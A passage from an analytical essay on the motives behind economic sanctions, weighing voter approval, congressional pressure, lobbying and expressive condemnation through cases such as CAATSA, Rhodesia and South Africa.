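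Attia's result could also reflect the legislative motive. When the president's party is weak in Congress, a strong opposition may be forcing sanctions on a reluctant president. This would explain the link with unemployment less easily, though members of Congress also have reasons to prefer sanctions that don't hurt their constituents. The same doubt applies to Liou's similar finding that governments were more likely to impose sanctions when they faced large nonviolent protest movements and strong opposition parties. Violent unrest had no comparable effect.

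Shmuel (2024), in *The Consequences of Electoral Uncertainty in Foreign Policy-Making*, links opinion polls to threats, uses of force and sanctions. As elections approach, popular leaders tend to avoid risky actions abroad, while unpopular ones are more likely to take them in the hope of gaining support.

An unpopular leader can find such a gamble worthwhile even if sanctions lower approval on average. For example, a president with 46 percent approval who needs 50 percent to win an election next month would have about an 18 percent chance of reaching it if approval varies as much as it did in Whang's data. If sanctions lowered approval by half a point on average but also made it less predictable, adding a swing of their own with a standard deviation of 3 points, that chance would rise to about 20 percent. For a president who starts at 54 percent, the same sanctions would cut the chance of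 staying above 50 percent from 82 to 75 percent.

Some leaders may therefore use sanctions to win votes, although Webb finds that sanctions are unpopular on average. In principle, a desperate leader might even prefer an expensive sanction, because its effect on voters is harder to predict. The presidents Attia studied did the opposite, but her data cover economic trouble and weakness in Congress, which a president can face long before an election.

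### Acting on a mistaken belief

Defenders of the home-voter motive can reply to the approval studies that leaders act on the reward they expect, whether or not they get it. A president who wrongly believed that sanctions were popular would still impose them to gain approval. Walentek developed this idea in the 2024 version of *Experience Open to Interpretation*, which includes a formal model of leaders with confirmation bias, who read unclear evidence as support for what they already believe.

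Presidents get unclear evidence about whether sanctions raise their approval. If sanctions had no effect on approval, it would still rise after about half of them, and probably after more than half if presidents tend to impose sanctions when approval is temporarily low. Carter and Reagan each imposed 37 sanctions in Whang's data. They therefore had many chances to see their approval rise and credit their own firmness, and they could blame any falls on petrol prices or the press.

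Presidents' beliefs also appear to influence their sanctions policy. Silva (2026), in *Offense–Defense Balance and Sanctions Backfire*, links differences in how Obama and Trump used sanctions against Iran to what each administration believed about how well sanctions work and what they cost. To study presidents' beliefs about voters, however, researchers have mostly had to rely on the timing of sanctions, which is ambiguous evidence. Walentek found that presidents were more likely to carry out threats after low approval, and Whang found a weak tendency to impose sanctions when approval was low. But *Does Public Opinion Constrain Presidential Unilateralism?* (2019) finds that presidents take major unilateral action more often when their approval is rising, and that low approval holds them back. Sanctions may be an exception because they are easy to impose, but the same foreign crisis could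 also have lowered approval and led to the sanctions.

The mistaken-belief argument seems plausible for sanctions that do little harm at home, because a leader who misjudges voters loses almost nothing. It can explain more harmful ones only if leaders overestimate the reward and also expect voters to overlook the harm. Attia's findings suggest that leaders don't expect voters to overlook it. If presidents thought that voters rewarded firmness however much it hurt them, they would have no electoral reason to choose sanctions that do little harm at home.

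A better defence is that leaders impose sanctions to avoid losing approval. Voters may punish a president who does nothing about a shocking offence, so sanctions could be worth imposing even if approval stays the same. Most approval studies would miss this benefit because they compare months with sanctions to months without them, and many of the months without sanctions had no offence to punish. The right comparison is with offences that the president left unpunished. The closest evidence is Walentek's finding that presidents who made empty threats lost no approval. But presidents probably drop the threats that voters care least about. The home-voter motive is therefore hardest to dismiss when an offence has outraged the public and the leader can't ignore it.

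A similar fear may help explain why some sanctions last so long. Using data on American sanctions imposed between 1990 and 2018, Attia found that presidents with higher approval were more likely to lift sanctions even though the target had not given in. A president with low approval may worry that voters will see lifting them as surrender. Sanctions that began for some other reason could then continue, at growing expense, because no president feels popular enough to end them.

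## Legislatures and interest groups that force sanctions on presidents

A president who would rather leave an offence unpunished may have little choice if Congress passes a law requiring sanctions. Under the legislative motive, a sanction can do the president and the country more harm than good, provided it suits the legislators who vote for it or the groups that lobby them. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where the constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign trade.

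### Why legislators want sanctions that presidents don't

The political scientist Jordan Tama argues in *The Water's Edge is Muddier Than You Think* (2017) that voters hold presidents responsible for how the country fares, but members of Congress mainly for the positions they take. In an interview with Grossmann (2024), *Why foreign policy is still bipartisan*, Tama adds that members therefore take popular positions even when these make it harder for the president to negotiate. A senator who votes for sanctions gets credit immediately, while the president has to deal with the consequences if the target retaliates or talks collapse.

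Sanctions bills are also easy to pass. They rarely need public money and often win support from both parties, as Tama (2025) notes in *How Congress Can Shape America's Use of Economic Sanctions*. Alter (2018), in *Sanctions Are Congress's Path Back to Foreign Policy Relevance*, calls them a win-win for members, who can show constituents that they are doing something about a foreign threat without risking military action.

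In terms of the opening equation, a legislator receives an audience benefit but bears almost none of the cost of failure. The sunk cost matters to the legislator only if it falls on their own constituents. An embargo could cost the country $10 billion without hurting a member whose district sells nothing to the target, while a member from a wheat district might lose the next election over it.

Legislators also have motives that don't depend on votes. *Bipartisanship in a Polarized Age*, an earlier paper by Tama on sanctions against Russia, Iran and China, finds that members of both parties tend to see the world differently from the president and favour harsher measures. Some sanctions are also partly meant to discipline the president. Blanc and Weiss (2019), in *Congress Must Seriously Rethink Current Russia Sanctions Policy*, describe an urge in both parties to rebuke the Trump administration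 for having no strategy towards Russia. A sanction can serve this purpose whatever its effect on Russia.

### How often Congress gets its way

Most sanctions bills never become law. Members introduced more than 350 in the Congress of 2021 and 2022, according to *U.S. Sanctions* (Collins-Chase 2022). At least one chamber passed more than 30 of them, and the president signed seven, or about 2 percent of those introduced. But many bills are only gestures, so this rate is a poor measure of what Congress can do when it is determined.

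Cases in which Congress and the president disagree are more useful to study. In *Forcing the President's Hand*, Tama (2020) collected more than a hundred legislative proposals for sanctions and studied two decades of congressional action on Iran. Legislators overcame presidential opposition "with surprising frequency", and presidents often signed and carried out sanctions they considered unwise.

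In 2011, Congress wanted to punish foreign banks that handled oil payments through Iran's central bank. The Obama administration publicly lobbied against the plan because it feared the plan would raise oil prices and damage its diplomacy. Congress put the sanctions into the annual defence bill anyway, and Obama gave in. According to Alter, the sanctions helped halve Iran's oil exports between 2012 and 2015.

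Some of these victories may be less complete than they look, because a president can benefit from a measure while opposing it. Alter says the Obama administration played good cop to Congress's bad cop before the nuclear deal with Iran. The 2011 law also let the administration exempt countries that significantly reduced their purchases, which gave it some control over the effect on oil prices. The law was aimed at foreign banks, making it a secondary sanction, a type of measure that the Congressional Research Service's *Iran* (2020) describes as targeting other countries' business with Iran. Secondary sanctions let Congress be tough while foreign companies lose most of the trade.

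Congress is more cautious about sanctions when Americans would lose sales. *The Domestic and International Sources of Legislative Action on Economic Sanctions*, a 2026 paper by Tama and a co-author, separately analyses the introduction and passage of sanctions bills between 1987 and 2014. According to American University's summary, members were more likely to propose sanctions against countries that broke international norms or threatened global security, but less likely to approve sanctions against major buyers of American exports.

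This makes sense, since a member risks almost nothing by introducing a bill, while passing one can put constituents out of work. The pattern could have another cause, because big customers also tend to be allies or major powers that Congress might spare anyway. But Tama's earlier case studies also support the first explanation. In a memo for PONARS Eurasia, the political scientist Mikhail Alexseev reports Tama's finding that corporate lobbying influenced decisions on sanctions against China, but not against Iran or Russia, where American companies had less to lose.

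### How a law binds a president

A sanctions law can leave the president almost no choice or almost complete freedom. Its effect depends on which of these provisions Congress includes:

| Provision | Effect on the president | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory trigger | Must impose sanctions once a stated event occurs | The 1994 law on nuclear tests |
| Waiver | May decline to impose them by declaring that this serves the national interest | The 2017 law on Russia |
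| Certification | May lift them after declaring that the target has met set conditions | The 2019 Caesar Act on Syria, with six conditions |
| Reporting duty | Must explain decisions to Congress | The 2017 law on Russia |
| Congressional review | Must give Congress time to block the lifting of sanctions | 30 days in the 2017 law, 90 days in two 2022 laws on Russia |
| Expiry date | Loses the sanctions unless Congress renews the law | The Caesar Act, every five years |

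Tama recommends combining a sanctions mandate with a waiver. The president can then avoid the sanctions only by issuing a formal decision that critics can attack. Tama reports that most sanctions laws with waivers still lead the executive branch to impose sanctions.

The waiver probably matters most for sanctions that would hurt the president badly, though. If the political harm from issuing a waiver is W, the president will impose the sanction when its payoff, U, is at least −W. In the opening example, the payoff was −1.3 for a leader who felt a quarter of the sunk cost and −5.8 for one who felt all of it. If W is 2, the first leader will impose the sanction and the second will waive it. Most laws with waivers could therefore lead to sanctions because most sanctions hurt presidents little. Tama's finding doesn't show that such laws can force a president to accept a sanction that would hurt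 him badly.

In 2007 Tom Lantos, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the executive branch had never sanctioned a foreign oil company under the law that first authorized sanctions on foreign investment in Iran's oil industry, according to The Forward's *Clash Brewing Over Iran*. He blamed its free use of the waiver and other flexibility in the law. Sanctions would have meant a quarrel with the allied countries where some of those companies were based.

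### The Russia sanctions law of 2017

The Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act, or CAATSA, is one of the clearest cases of Congress overruling a president. Donald Trump had promised better relations with Russia, and Congress feared that he would lift the sanctions imposed over Ukraine and over Russian interference in the 2016 election. The Senate passed the bill 98 to 2 and the House 419 to 3, far more than the two thirds needed to override a veto. Trump signed it in August 2017 but complained of "clearly unconstitutional provisions", as The Forward reported in *Trump Signs New Iran Sanctions Into Law Over His Own Objections*.

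Republican voters had not asked for the law. In a January 2017 Gallup poll cited by Alexseev, only 17 percent of Republicans who had heard the allegations of Russian hacking thought that the American response didn't go far enough, while 35 percent thought it went too far. Alexseev argues that Republican leaders distrusted Russia more than their voters did, and that both parties wanted to protect Congress's power over sanctions. The Democratic leader in the Senate, Chuck Schumer, even let Republicans take credit for the proposal for Congress to review any easing of sanctions. Unlike the home-voter motive, the legislative motive therefore doesn't require much demand from the general public.

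The law turned earlier presidential orders into statute and made many of the sanctions mandatory, according to a summary by the think tank CNAS (2017). It also required the president to report to Congress before easing them and gave Congress a chance to object by passing a joint resolution. But the president can veto that resolution, so blocking a determined president would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers, the same majority Congress needed to force the law on Trump.

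The White House missed the law's deadlines for several months and argued that the law's existence alone was already deterring Russia. The Treasury announced its first sanctions under the law on 15 March 2018, more than seven months after Trump signed it. They covered Russian cyber officials and two intelligence agencies that were already under American sanctions, so they cost the United States very little. Alter still considers it unusual for Congress to have forced a president even this far. The administration later imposed many of the other sanctions the law required, although it could have waived them.

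A more expensive sanction didn't last. In April 2018 the Treasury sanctioned the Russian company Rusal, one of the world's largest aluminium producers. Aluminium prices jumped and European manufacturers feared for their supplies. The Treasury repeatedly postponed the deadline for customers to stop dealing with Rusal, then agreed to lift the sanctions once its main owner, Oleg Deripaska, reduced his stake. In January 2019 the House voted 362 to 53 to block the deal, but its opponents in the Senate got only 57 of the 60 votes they needed to proceed.

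Lawyers also disagree about whether Congress can bind a president this tightly. Alter argues that presidents have no inherent power to refuse sanctions that Congress requires, because the Constitution gives Congress control over foreign commerce. *Trumping Congress*, a note in the Texas Law Review, argues instead that the president controls diplomacy and may disregard parts of CAATSA that obstruct it. The note relies on a 2015 Supreme Court ruling that Congress could not make the State Department list Israel as the birthplace on the passports of Americans born in Jerusalem.

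Congress can pass a sanctions bill by a large majority without forcing the president to do anything. In August 2026 the Senate passed another bill on Russia by 86 votes to 11 (Raufoglu, *US House Launches Push For Sweeping Russia, Iran Sanctions Bill*). The bill had moved forward only after its sponsor, Senator Lindsey Graham, announced a deal with the White House (CBS News, *House passes Russia sanctions bill, overcoming opposition from Democratic leaders*, 2026). Trump signed it in September. It lets the president set tariffs as high as 100 percent on imports from the five countries that buy the most Russian oil or gas, but three House Democrats complained that it failed "to mandate sanctions on Russia" (Xinhua, *Trump signs Russia sanctions bill into law*, 2026).

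Hillman and Harrell (2026), in *The Russia Sanctions Bill Would Give the President Permanent, Unnecessary, and Almost Unfettered Tariff Authority*, criticised the bill while it was before Congress. Trump had sanctioned only two Russian companies since returning to office, and they suspected that the tariff powers were the bill's main attraction for him. Under the version they examined, the president could waive any of the measures in the national interest, and Congress could try to stop the president from ending tariffs but not from imposing them. The Senate's version also required the president to justify the rate of each tariff, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sanction Putin's war machine* (2026). The tariffs could be very expensive for Americans, but the president would largely decide whether to impose them.

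### Producers who profit from sanctions

Some groups lobby for sanctions because they expect to profit from them. Kaempfer and Lowenberg (1989), in *Sanctioning South Africa*, treat sanctions like any other trade regulation, which lowers a country's total income but raises some people's incomes. For example, a ban on imported shirts might cost 100 million households $3 each and earn ten clothing makers $20 million each. The country would be $100 million worse off, but few households would complain to Congress about $3, while every clothing maker would have good reason to hire a lobbyist.

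Kaempfer and Lowenberg think that these producers usually need allies, because sanctions also hurt other people, who will oppose them. The allies may want to change the target's policy, or they may value taking a stand whatever its effect. The resulting sanctions should mostly restrict imports that compete with the sender's own industries, even if this does the target little harm. A government trying to do the most damage would instead restrict goods that the target sells in large quantities and can't easily sell elsewhere.

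They tested this on the sanctions that Western countries and Japan imposed on South Africa in 1986. Congress enacted the American sanctions over President Reagan's veto. Of the nine categories of goods that at least one sender restricted, seven were imports: steel, iron, coal, uranium, textiles, farm products and Krugerrand gold coins. The two export categories were oil, which the United States and most of Europe hardly exported, and computers and other equipment for the agencies that enforced apartheid.

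The trade figures suggest that the American import bans could do little damage:

| South African product | American purchases in 1985 | American share of South Africa's sales to rich countries | South Africa's share of world trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron and steel | $294 million | 31.2% | 1.6% |
| Coal | $43 million | 3.3% | 7.1% |
| Clothing | $41 million | 64.8% | 0.1% |

A ban would hurt South Africa only if it cut off a large share of the country's sales of a product that would be hard to sell elsewhere. The United States bought most of the clothing that South Africa sold to rich countries, but these sales were so small relative to the world market that South Africa could probably find other buyers. Coal was South Africa's most vulnerable export, but Europe and Japan, which bought about $1.2 billion of the $1.3 billion sold to rich countries, didn't ban it. Canada banned South African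 coal but bought none. The United States and Canada also exported coal, and their mines stood to gain if Europe stopped buying from South Africa.

This is good evidence that the senders avoided expensive measures, but weaker evidence that lobbyists chose them. A government that wanted to condemn apartheid at little expense would also ban goods it could easily buy elsewhere. Some of the explanations also seem to have come after the fact. Kaempfer and Lowenberg admit that the bans on coal and uranium seem to contradict their theory, since power companies would oppose both, and then suggest that antinuclear campaigners may have wanted the uranium ban. American sugar producers gained nothing when South Africa lost its sugar quota, because the government gave the quota to the Philippines.

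### Farmers and the nuclear tests of 1998

The interest-group theory can explain an expensive import ban, because consumers each lose a little and rarely organise. Export bans are harder to explain this way, because the losers are producers. Export bans are also likely to be short-lived if those producers have influence in Congress.

American farmers had enough influence to get sanctions eased in 1998. A 1994 law required the president to impose sanctions on any country outside the five recognised nuclear powers that tested a nuclear device, and it contained no waiver. India and Pakistan tested nuclear devices in May 1998, and President Clinton imposed the sanctions. The sanctions cut off the government credit guarantees that helped Pakistan buy American wheat, much of it from the Pacific Northwest. By mid-July, Congress had passed an exemption for farm exports, with a Senate vote of 98 to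 0, and Clinton had signed it. In October, Congress let the president waive most of the other sanctions for a year.

The trigger worked as designed, since Clinton had no legal way to avoid imposing the sanctions. But it restricted only the president, and Congress could change the law as soon as constituents complained. Members had a reasonable argument for the exemption, because Pakistan could have bought its wheat from Australia or Canada, but the same could be said of almost any export that other countries also sell. Automatic penalties in an AI agreement would be similarly weak if a legislature could quickly exempt the industries they hurt.

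### Diasporas in swing states

Emigrants from a dictatorship may want sanctions on it even if they have no money at stake. *Sanctioning the Homeland* tests whether their votes matter by examining sanctions that the United States imposed between 1946 and 2005 to bring down dictatorships. When a diaspora's share of the electorate in swing states was one percentage point larger, the chance of such sanctions on its homeland was 11 percentage points higher. If the swing states had 30 million voters in total, one point would be 300,000 people.

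The study also uses the size of these diasporas to estimate whether the sanctions worked. A large diaspora in swing states makes sanctions more likely, but its location within the United States shouldn't otherwise affect whether a dictator survives. The study found no clear increase in regime change, and its estimates make an increase of more than 12 percentage points unlikely. This result fits the idea that presidents impose these sanctions to win votes at home, though diasporas can also affect their homelands in other ways, such as by sending money.

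This influence works through the president, who can impose most sanctions without Congress and needs to win swing states, so it is partly a case of the home-voter motive. Presidents may also gain a reward that the approval studies would miss, because a few hundred thousand grateful voters in Florida can decide an election while barely affecting a national approval rating.

### Is Congress too weak to matter?

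Whang doubts that Congress explains much, because it is weak in foreign policy and the president usually decides. Whang can point out that the approval results hardly changed when sanctions initiated by Congress were left out. But that shows only that those sanctions didn't distort the estimated effect on approval. A president could gain the same 1.2 points of approval from a sanction that Congress had forced through.

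Tama answers the objection more directly by studying cases where the president resisted and finding that Congress often won. Whang is probably right about the typical sanction, which a president imposes by declaring a national emergency. But Congress was behind some of the most important American sanctions of recent decades, including those on Iran's oil, on investment in Syria and on human rights abusers in more than 50 countries.

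The legislative motive is a less convincing explanation for sanctions that seriously hurt the sender. Congress is less willing to approve sanctions on major customers, and it abandoned the ban on farm credit within weeks. This fits Attia's finding that presidents whose party is weak in Congress avoid expensive sanctions.

Congress may do more to keep sanctions in place than to start expensive ones. In *A story of institutional misfit*, Hatipoğlu (2014) found that American sanctions that began as laws lasted longer than those that began as executive orders, and attributed this to the number of people who can block a repeal. The laws may also have lasted longer because Congress legislates mainly against governments that were never likely to give in.

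The Jackson–Vanik amendment of 1974 denied the Soviet Union normal trade status until it let Jews and other religious minorities emigrate. After the Soviet collapse Russia almost immediately allowed open emigration, and hundreds of thousands of Jews left, according to Brookings. Congress nevertheless kept the amendment in force against Russia until 2012. It acted only after Russia joined the World Trade Organization, when keeping the amendment would have denied American exporters the benefits of Russia's membership.

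## Sanctions as condemnation for its own sake

A government with an expressive motive imposes a costly sanction only to condemn the offence, whereas a leader who wants votes, a tougher reputation or peace with Congress hopes to gain something from it. Someone who walks out of an offensive speech may also want only to condemn it, without expecting the speaker to stop.

Condemnation for its own sake could explain why governments keep imposing sanctions that don't change the target's behavior. But scholars use "expressive" and "symbolic" for several different things, some of which are other motives relabeled.

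### What scholars mean by "expressive"

According to Nossal's *International Sanctions as International Punishment* (1989), the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung wrote in 1959 about behaviour that releases the tension built up in a conflict, whether or not it helps to settle the conflict. A government that imposes sanctions for this reason is venting its anger.

Galtung's *On the Effects of International Economic Sanctions* (1967), which takes its examples from Rhodesia, treats condemnation as a message to others. In a passage that Whang quotes, Galtung wrote that when military action is impossible and doing nothing looks like complicity, sanctions can still express morality by sending everyone a clear signal of disapproval. This differs from condemnation for its own sake because a signal needs an audience, while anger can be expressed without one.

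In 1986 the political scientist James Lindsay listed five aims of sanctions: making the target comply, subverting its government, deterring later offences, international symbolism and domestic symbolism. International symbolism concerns what foreign governments think of the sender, and domestic symbolism concerns what its own citizens think. Whang also separates the two, because winning votes and gaining respect abroad are different reasons for a leader to choose sanctions.

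"Symbolic" can also describe a sanction's effect rather than its purpose. Love (2025), in *Why Being Sanctioned Changes How You Think*, uses the word for sanctions that do the target no material harm. Economists use "expressive" in a further sense. *Expressive behavior in economics and politics* defines expressive behaviour as acts and declarations that confirm a person's identity, such as voting.

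| Meaning | What the sender wants | Motive |
|---|---|---|
| Release of tension (Galtung, 1959) | To vent its anger | Expressive |
| Signal of disapproval (Galtung, 1967) | Others to know where it stands | Disputed |
| Retribution for a wrong (Nossal) | The wrongdoer to suffer | Expressive |
| Domestic symbolism (Lindsay) | Its own citizens to approve | Home-voter |
| Confirmation of identity (economists) | To act as the kind of country it believes it is | Expressive |
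| No material harm (Love) | Could be anything | Any |

### Britain and Rhodesia

On 11 November 1965 the white-minority government of Ian Smith declared Rhodesia, a British colony, independent. Britain was unwilling to use force but could hardly keep trading as usual. Lindsay argued that without sanctions, most countries would have concluded that Britain approved of Smith's government.

The expressive explanation is most convincing in a case like this. If Britain had ruled out war and could not tolerate appearing to accept Smith, sanctions were worth imposing even if they never changed his behaviour. This explanation does not require assuming that British ministers foolishly expected too much of sanctions or cared only about votes.

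The cost of sanctions strengthens the argument, because a government that gives up trade shows that expressing its disapproval is worth at least that much to it. Baldwin, who rejects the contrast between symbolic and instrumental sanctions, agrees that sanctions made international condemnation of Rhodesia and South Africa more credible. Arı and Sonmez, in *Human rights violations and public support for sanctions*, also cite Galtung for the idea that sanctions, though costly, may serve an expressive purpose by reinforcing morality. The cost only has to show that the sender is sincere in condemning the current offence, whereas under the reputation motive it has to persuade foreign governments that the sender will punish the next one.

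By this standard, much of the world's condemnation of Rhodesia proved little. Galtung reviewed a United Nations summary of the measures sixty governments had reported taking by March 1966. Socialist countries mostly used verbal measures, such as refusing to recognise Smith's government, while Commonwealth and African countries made more use of economic sanctions. The less a country traded with Rhodesia, the more complete its boycott was. Galtung warned that the summary was only a press release, but the pattern is what one would expect if governments condemned Smith most firmly where it cost them least.

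The gaps in the sanctions are harder to interpret. Galtung cites estimates that export sanctions were 70 percent effective for West Germany, 60 percent for France, 45 percent for the United States, 30 percent for Zambia, and zero for South Africa, Malawi, the Congo and Portugal's territories. South Africa and Portugal sided with Smith, but Zambia was a neighbour with a vulnerable economy. Because a sacrifice is evidence of sincerity only relative to what the sender can afford, Zambia's low figure doesn't show that it cared less about white rule than West Germany did.

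Norway banned trade with Rhodesia but exempted shipments contracted before 27 November 1965. Its trade with Rhodesia rose quickly after the declaration of independence and did not decline steadily until the summer of 1966. Galtung compared this to rewarding a child for misbehaving at breakfast and punishing it in the afternoon. The delay should have mattered a great deal to a government using punishment to change Rhodesia's behaviour, but less to one that mainly wanted to condemn Smith publicly, since it had already done so.

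Some of Britain's own measures look almost purely expressive. Britain announced that only its embassies and consulates could lawfully issue visas for Rhodesia, and reserved the right to turn away people who had applied to Smith's representatives. The rule probably did little economic damage, but by making it Britain denied that Smith's government had any authority.

The oil embargo looks different, because people expected it to achieve something. The oil expert Walter Levy predicted, in a report that the UN Secretary-General circulated, that the embargo would significantly affect Rhodesia's economy and put pressure on Smith by mid-1966. Galtung was sceptical. Oil met only 27 percent of Rhodesia's energy needs, and a newspaper reported in February 1966 that people were bringing in about 150,000 litres of petrol a day by car from South Africa and Mozambique, half of normal consumption. Galtung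 also discusses how Harold Wilson, the British prime minister, thought Rhodesia could be made to comply. Britain therefore hoped sanctions would change Rhodesia's behaviour, even though condemnation alone may have been enough reason to impose them.

### Wrongs that people hear about from far away

In *Are Sanctions Instrumental or Expressive?*, Paldam (2025) uses the expressive motive to explain why sanctions have become more common. People now know more about other countries, so they find more governments whose conduct seems bad enough that their own government must act. The further away the offending country is, the fewer options there are, but a trade sanction is always possible. Politicians know that research has found that sanctions have only modest effects on the target's policy. Paldam therefore argues that many sanctions are expressive, in that they let politicians say they are doing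 something, which makes the public feel good.

The argument that states impose sanctions to condemn for its own sake fits the growth in sanctions, and it doesn't require voters or politicians to misjudge how well sanctions work. But politicians who expect no concessions from the target may have reasons other than condemnation, such as a desire for a reputation abroad or pressure from their legislature.

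Paldam's explanation also combines the home-voter motive of politicians, who want approval for being seen to do something, with the expressive motive of citizens, who feel good because their country has acted. The approval studies, in which presidents gain little or nothing from sanctions, count against the politicians' motive but not the citizens', because people can be glad that their country took a stand without thinking any better of the president.

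A country can even adopt an expensive sanction because its citizens enjoy expressing support for it, although none of them would pay for it individually. Suppose a sanction would cost each of a million voters £50, and each gets £1 worth of satisfaction from supporting it. If each voter has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the matter, the expected cost of supporting the sanction is a two-hundredth of a penny. Each voter therefore has reason to support it, but if it goes ahead, each ends up £49 worse off. *Expressive behavior in economics and politics* calls such outcomes expressive-policy traps.

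This weakens the idea that a sanction's cost proves the sender's sincerity. The country in the example gives up £50 million to condemn an offence, though its citizens value the condemnation at only £1 million. A foreign observer who saw only the sacrifice would greatly overestimate how much citizens valued the condemnation. Surveys can give a better estimate by asking about willingness to pay, the largest personal cost a citizen says he or she would accept for a policy.

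### Punishing a wrong

Nossal thinks most scholars have overlooked a plainer reason for sanctions, which is to punish. The Latin word *sanctio* meant the penalty for breaking a law, especially for violating something sacred. In Nossal's account, a sanction differs from other economic pressure because the sender means it as punishment for an act it considers morally wrong.

A court may fine a driver to deter speeding, jail a witness until he agrees to testify, or imprison a murderer because he deserves it. The first two punishments fail if drivers keep speeding or the witness stays silent. The third is retribution, which looks back at the crime and succeeds as soon as the murderer suffers. Nossal argues that retribution "always 'works'", and that this may be why governments keep using sanctions even though scholars consider them ineffective.

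Hufbauer makes a similar comparison with criminal law. He writes that senders may be quite satisfied with the punishment and deterrence they achieve, even if the target never reforms.

The best evidence for retribution comes from offences that are already over. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, killing 269 people. No concession could have brought the passengers back, and Nossal notes that such an incident was highly unlikely to happen again, yet there was still a desire to punish the Soviet Union. Rhodesia is weaker evidence, because Smith's government could have ended its offence by giving way. Nossal finds the same desire for retribution in the American response to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, which included the 1980 grain embargo.

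Many people find this motive disreputable, and Nossal distinguishes it from sadism. Sadists enjoy causing pain, whether or not their victims have done anything wrong. A librarian who keeps fining a borrower for refusing to return a book isn't a sadist, even if the fines obviously aren't working.

A more serious difficulty is that punishment normally requires an authority. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes defined it as harm that a public authority inflicts on someone for breaking the law, and called other harm an act of hostility. No world government exists to punish states. Nossal therefore prefers the definition of the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, for whom punishment is an evil suffered for an evil done. That definition is enough to explain what the sender wants, but the target may still see sanctions as an act of hostility. Hofer (2020) argues in *Creating and contesting hierarchy* that targets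 may resent the authority senders claim over them, and may challenge it as a result.

Governments are also selective about what they punish. In July 1988 an American cruiser shot down Iran Air flight 655, killing 290 people. Western leaders had called the Soviet attack on a Korean airliner murder, but most treated this one as a tragic accident, and nobody supported Iran's call for sanctions on the United States. Beliefs about intent could justify some of the difference, as they do in a criminal court. But they can't explain why Washington condemned only some of the invasions of the 1970s and 1980s, when Indonesia invaded East Timor, Tanzania invaded Uganda and the United States itself invaded Grenada. Nossal accepts that a government's sense of wrongdoing often depends on an amoral calculation, so retribution may explain why an outraged government imposes sanctions, but often not why it is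 outraged.

Retribution does not always work either, because the harm has to reach the people responsible. *From Condemnation to Action?* (2026), a history of the UN sanctions on Rhodesia and South Africa, finds that white elites in both countries accepted economic isolation in order to keep minority rule, and were able to shift many of the costs onto African workers. By Nossal's own definition, retribution is effective only to the extent that the offender suffers, so a government that really wanted it should have cared a great deal about who bore those costs.

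Even condemnation that does no economic harm can have effects the sender didn't want. Love studied the sanctions that China imposed on Western lawmakers between July 2020 and March 2021. These had little practical effect on Senator Ted Cruz, for example, who held all his assets in the United States and had no plans to visit China. Love used language models to measure the emotions in the lawmakers' tweets that referred to China, and found that the tweets became significantly more negative after the lawmakers were sanctioned. Love argues that targets take sanctions as a sign that the sender is an enemy, whether or not the sanctions hurt. A sender that only wants to condemn might not care, but the hostility is a further disadvantage if it hopes for the target's cooperation later.

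### Baldwin's objection

Baldwin thinks the contrast between symbolic and instrumental sanctions is false. A government that sends a signal wants to change what somebody thinks, and changing what other governments think is a normal part of foreign policy. He compares such a sanction to a shot across a ship's bow, which is meant to have an effect without hitting anything.

He applies this to Lindsay's description of Rhodesia. Lindsay wrote that sanctions helped Britain avoid creating a negative image of itself. Other countries hold that image, so Britain was trying to influence them, although Lindsay's wording suggests it was not trying to influence anybody. Their opinion of Britain may have been no better after the sanctions than before, but the sanctions should be judged by how much worse it would have become if Britain had done nothing.

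The other half of the objection is that a low chance of success doesn't show that sanctions are symbolic. Scholars often reason that a government imposing sanctions that are unlikely to work must be making a gesture. Baldwin replies that a choice depends on the alternatives and their costs. Someone who buys a Chevrolet because they can't afford a Mercedes isn't making a merely symbolic purchase. Similarly, a government may choose sanctions because war would cost far more, even if war is more likely to succeed. Baldwin cites estimates that states achieve their aims in 40 to 72 percent of the wars they start, compared with about 35 percent for sanctions, but those rates don't account for the costs of the wars.

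An invented example shows how this works. As in the opening example, sanctions have a 10 percent chance of success, a benefit of 20 if the target gives way, and an overall payoff of −5.8. Force has a 60 percent chance of success, and a protest has a 1 percent chance. The sender also suffers a loss if it seems to condone the offence.

| Option | Expected gain from the target giving way | Costs of acting | Loss from seeming to condone the offence | Total |
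|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force | 12 | 30 | 0 | −18 |
| Sanctions | 2 | 7.8 | 0 | −5.8 |
| Diplomatic protest | 0.2 | 0 | 7 | −6.8 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 8 | −8 |

Sanctions are a bad option here, but the others are worse. As Baldwin says, a government could rationally choose them with no illusions about the target.

However, the result depends on the loss from seeming to condone the offence. Without that loss, doing nothing scores zero, which beats sanctions. The comparison with force explains why a government would prefer sanctions to war, but not why it would prefer them to doing nothing. The Chevrolet analogy has the same limitation. A Chevrolet is a cheaper car that still gets its owner to work, whereas a sanction with almost no chance of moving the target is more like a car that won't start. A government that imposes such a sanction must want it for some purpose other than moving the target.

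Baldwin would answer that seeming to condone an offence has real consequences, since other governments will think worse of the sender. That is often true, and it was probably true of Britain in the Commonwealth. But the consequences could also be angry voters, or ministers' own feeling that they had been party to something wrong. His reasoning shows that a government can rationally choose a sanction that is likely to fail, but not which of these consequences the government was trying to avoid.

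People can judge the alternatives to sanctions partly by what those alternatives express. After Smith's declaration, a Conservative member of parliament suggested that the Commonwealth raise perhaps £200 million for Rhodesia's schools, communications and economy, to prepare the country for independence by about 1980. The plan might have done more for African Rhodesians than an embargo whose costs employers could pass on to them, but it would have looked like a reward so soon after the declaration.

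### What survives the objection

Baldwin is right that symbolism aimed at foreigners is instrumental. If Britain wanted African governments to know that it opposed Smith, its sanctions were a means to that end even if Smith never noticed them. This motive differs slightly from the reputation motive, because a country can want others to consider it decent without wanting them to expect punishment. Galtung's signal to everyone is therefore expressive only if the sender doesn't care whether it changes anybody's mind.

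Symbolism aimed at voters also has a purpose. Baldwin is concerned with attempts to influence other countries, but a leader who wants citizens to think better of the government is trying to change beliefs too. *Instrumental or Symbolic?* (Walentek 2019) keeps the older vocabulary. It calls cooperation on sanctions instrumental when repeated dealings and reputation sustain it, and symbolic when leaders want a benefit from their audience at home. The difference between foreign and home audiences is important, but calling only the first kind of cooperation instrumental makes the second sound purposeless.

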